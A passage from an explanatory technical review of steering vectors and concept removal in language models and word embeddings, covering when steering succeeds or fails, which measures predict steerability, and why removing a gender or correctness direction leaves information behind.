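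On new questions, steering along the detecting direction, turned 15° towards the declining one, raised the model's refusal rate from 40% to 73% for obviously invented entities and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions. The model wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real things. This test included no other angle, so it is unclear whether the rotation caused the improvement. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, every angle from 0° to 90° produced a refusal rate between 80% and 90%, compared with 60% without steering.

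### Why failed steering is weak evidence of absence

The classifier found the information in Gemma, so the failure with the difference of means doesn't mean that the model lacks it. A model can represent something that a particular output doesn't depend on. When Galeone and colleagues removed the detecting direction, Gemma's prediction after the question about Norlandia stayed essentially the same.

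Steering may also fail because of the settings. The code-block markers remained in every answer at strengths below 2.5 and disappeared above 3.5, so an experimenter who tried only a strength of 2 would have found no effect. For questions about invented entities, the best strength was 15 in Gemma 2-2B, 5 in a Qwen model and 1, in the opposite direction, in a Llama model. The choice of layer and tokens matters too. Later layers may also use the concept in a way that a constant shift can't reproduce.

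The Llama model declined to answer about invented entities without any steering, so it must use some signal that distinguishes them from real ones. Yet its detecting and declining directions were nearly at right angles, as in Gemma. Galeone and colleagues infer that the signal takes a route their directions don't capture.

### Average success and individual failures

Early steering studies mostly reported average effects. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on individual questions in 40 multiple-choice datasets. The researchers steered a Llama and a Qwen model with contrastive activation addition and measured how much this raised the logit (the score before the softmax) of the answer matching the intended behaviour, relative to the other answer's. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended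 effect on almost half of the questions.

Part of the variation depended on whether the matching answer was A or B, or Yes or No, although Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the contrast sets. Suppose, for example, that steering adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the target behaviour and also adds 1.5 in favour of the letter A. The logit difference in favour of the target behaviour then rises by 2.5 when the matching answer is A and falls by 0.5 when it is B. The average effect is an increase of 1, but half of the questions move the wrong way. This fits the two clusters of effects that Tan and colleagues often saw in the datasets that were hardest to steer. Balancing removes the average difference between the letters from δ, but adding δ can still affect which letter the model chooses.

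The vectors also tended to work less well when a system or user prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. That is a problem in practice, because people want to steer models towards behaviour that the prompt doesn't already produce.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 such datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. The researchers also computed the vectors with seven kinds of prompt. Cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors steered about equally well on average. Successful steering therefore can't identify one vector as the model's direction for a behaviour.

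### What predicts successful steering

Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors had larger effects, and moved fewer questions the wrong way, on datasets where the activation differences of the training pairs agreed more with one another. They measured agreement as the average cosine between each difference and the steering vector, which is the mean of all the differences.

If the differences have equal length, agreement can be calculated from offset concentration with the formula for similarity to the mean. An agreement of 0.5 corresponds to a concentration of about 0.25. With the 250 pairs used, agreement would be only 0.06 if the differences had nothing in common, so including each difference in its own average hardly matters. But without a comparison with shuffled pairs, high agreement may reflect only the gap between the two classes.

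Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared this agreement with a signal-to-noise ratio that ignores the pairing:

SNR = ‖δ‖² / (E‖u‖² + E‖v‖²)

where u and v are the deviations of negative and positive activations from their class averages. By the formula for clusters, the typical cosine between the offsets of shuffled pairs is SNR/(1 + SNR), so the ratio amounts to a measure of how parallel the shuffled offsets are. An SNR of 0.25, for example, gives a typical cosine of 0.20.

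Across six models and 38 datasets, the two measures predicted steering about equally well.

| Measure | Uses the pairs? | Correlation with steering effect | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| agreement with the mean difference | yes | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| signal-to-noise ratio | no | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 |

The signal-to-noise ratio had the higher ordinary correlation in five of the six models, and agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation in all six. Knowing which texts are paired therefore adds little to predictions of steering, as we would expect when the steering vector doesn't depend on the pairing. Agreement among training differences is a useful predictor of steering, but it isn't separate evidence that matched pairs share an offset.

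Some of the correlation with effect size may reflect the length of the vectors. Contrastive activation addition uses the mean difference at its original length, so a longer vector changes the activations more at the same multiplier. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that the more steerable datasets have longer activation differences. Length is less likely to explain why steering moves answers the wrong way on fewer questions, since lengthening a vector doesn't reverse its direction.

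Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial activations with a known feature direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched this direction. But they added the other features as noise, not as attributes correlated with the class. Adding 0.8n to t raises ‖δ‖² from 1 to 1.64, so a nuisance can raise the ratio while pulling δ away from the target. A high ratio is evidence that steering will have an effect, but not that it will affect the right concept.

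### Removing gender from word embeddings

The best-known removal experiment, on word embeddings, is in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues. They used principal component analysis to compute a gender direction from the offsets of pairs such as *he* and *she*. They then removed the projection onto that direction from the vectors of words that should be neutral, such as occupation names. *Nurse* and *engineer* then both score zero on that direction, so any measure of bias based on this score shows the bias as completely removed.

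Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg tested the result differently in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They took the words with the strongest gender bias in the original embedding and clustered their vectors after the gender direction had been removed. The words still fell largely into one masculine and one feminine group. *Nurse* was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to words such as *receptionist*, which people also associate with women.

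For example, suppose feminine-associated occupations have vectors near (1, 1) and masculine-associated ones near (−1, −1), and the direction from *he* to *she* is (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves vectors near (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are still easy to separate because the direction contained only part of the difference between the two groups.

The difference between the two groups' means here is (2, 2). Subtracting each word vector's projection onto that direction would give both groups the same average, so no linear classifier could beat a constant prediction on those words. The words also couldn't form clusters that closely match the two groups, because such clusters have different averages. Gonen and Goldberg's result therefore shows that the groups' averages still differed after the removal, and that the removed direction did not capture all of the gender association.

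The choice of direction matters just as much for activations. *The Confidence Manifold* compares two ways of removing information about whether an answer is correct. One method trains a linear classifier, removes the direction of its weights, and repeats this 32 times. A new classifier trained afterwards still reached an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.75 in the five models. The other method removes a direction chosen to leave a linear classifier as little of this information as possible, and it reduced the AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51.

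Removing the direction of a classifier's weights doesn't make the class averages equal. In an earlier example, the difference of means was (1, 1) and the best weights were proportional to (1, 0.04). Removing that direction leaves a gap of about 0.96 between the averages, almost all of it in the second coordinate.

The paper describes the successful removal as evidence that the direction is necessary, but the removal shows only that a linear classifier needs it for detection. To show that the model itself needs the direction, the researchers would have to remove it while the model generates answers and count the errors.
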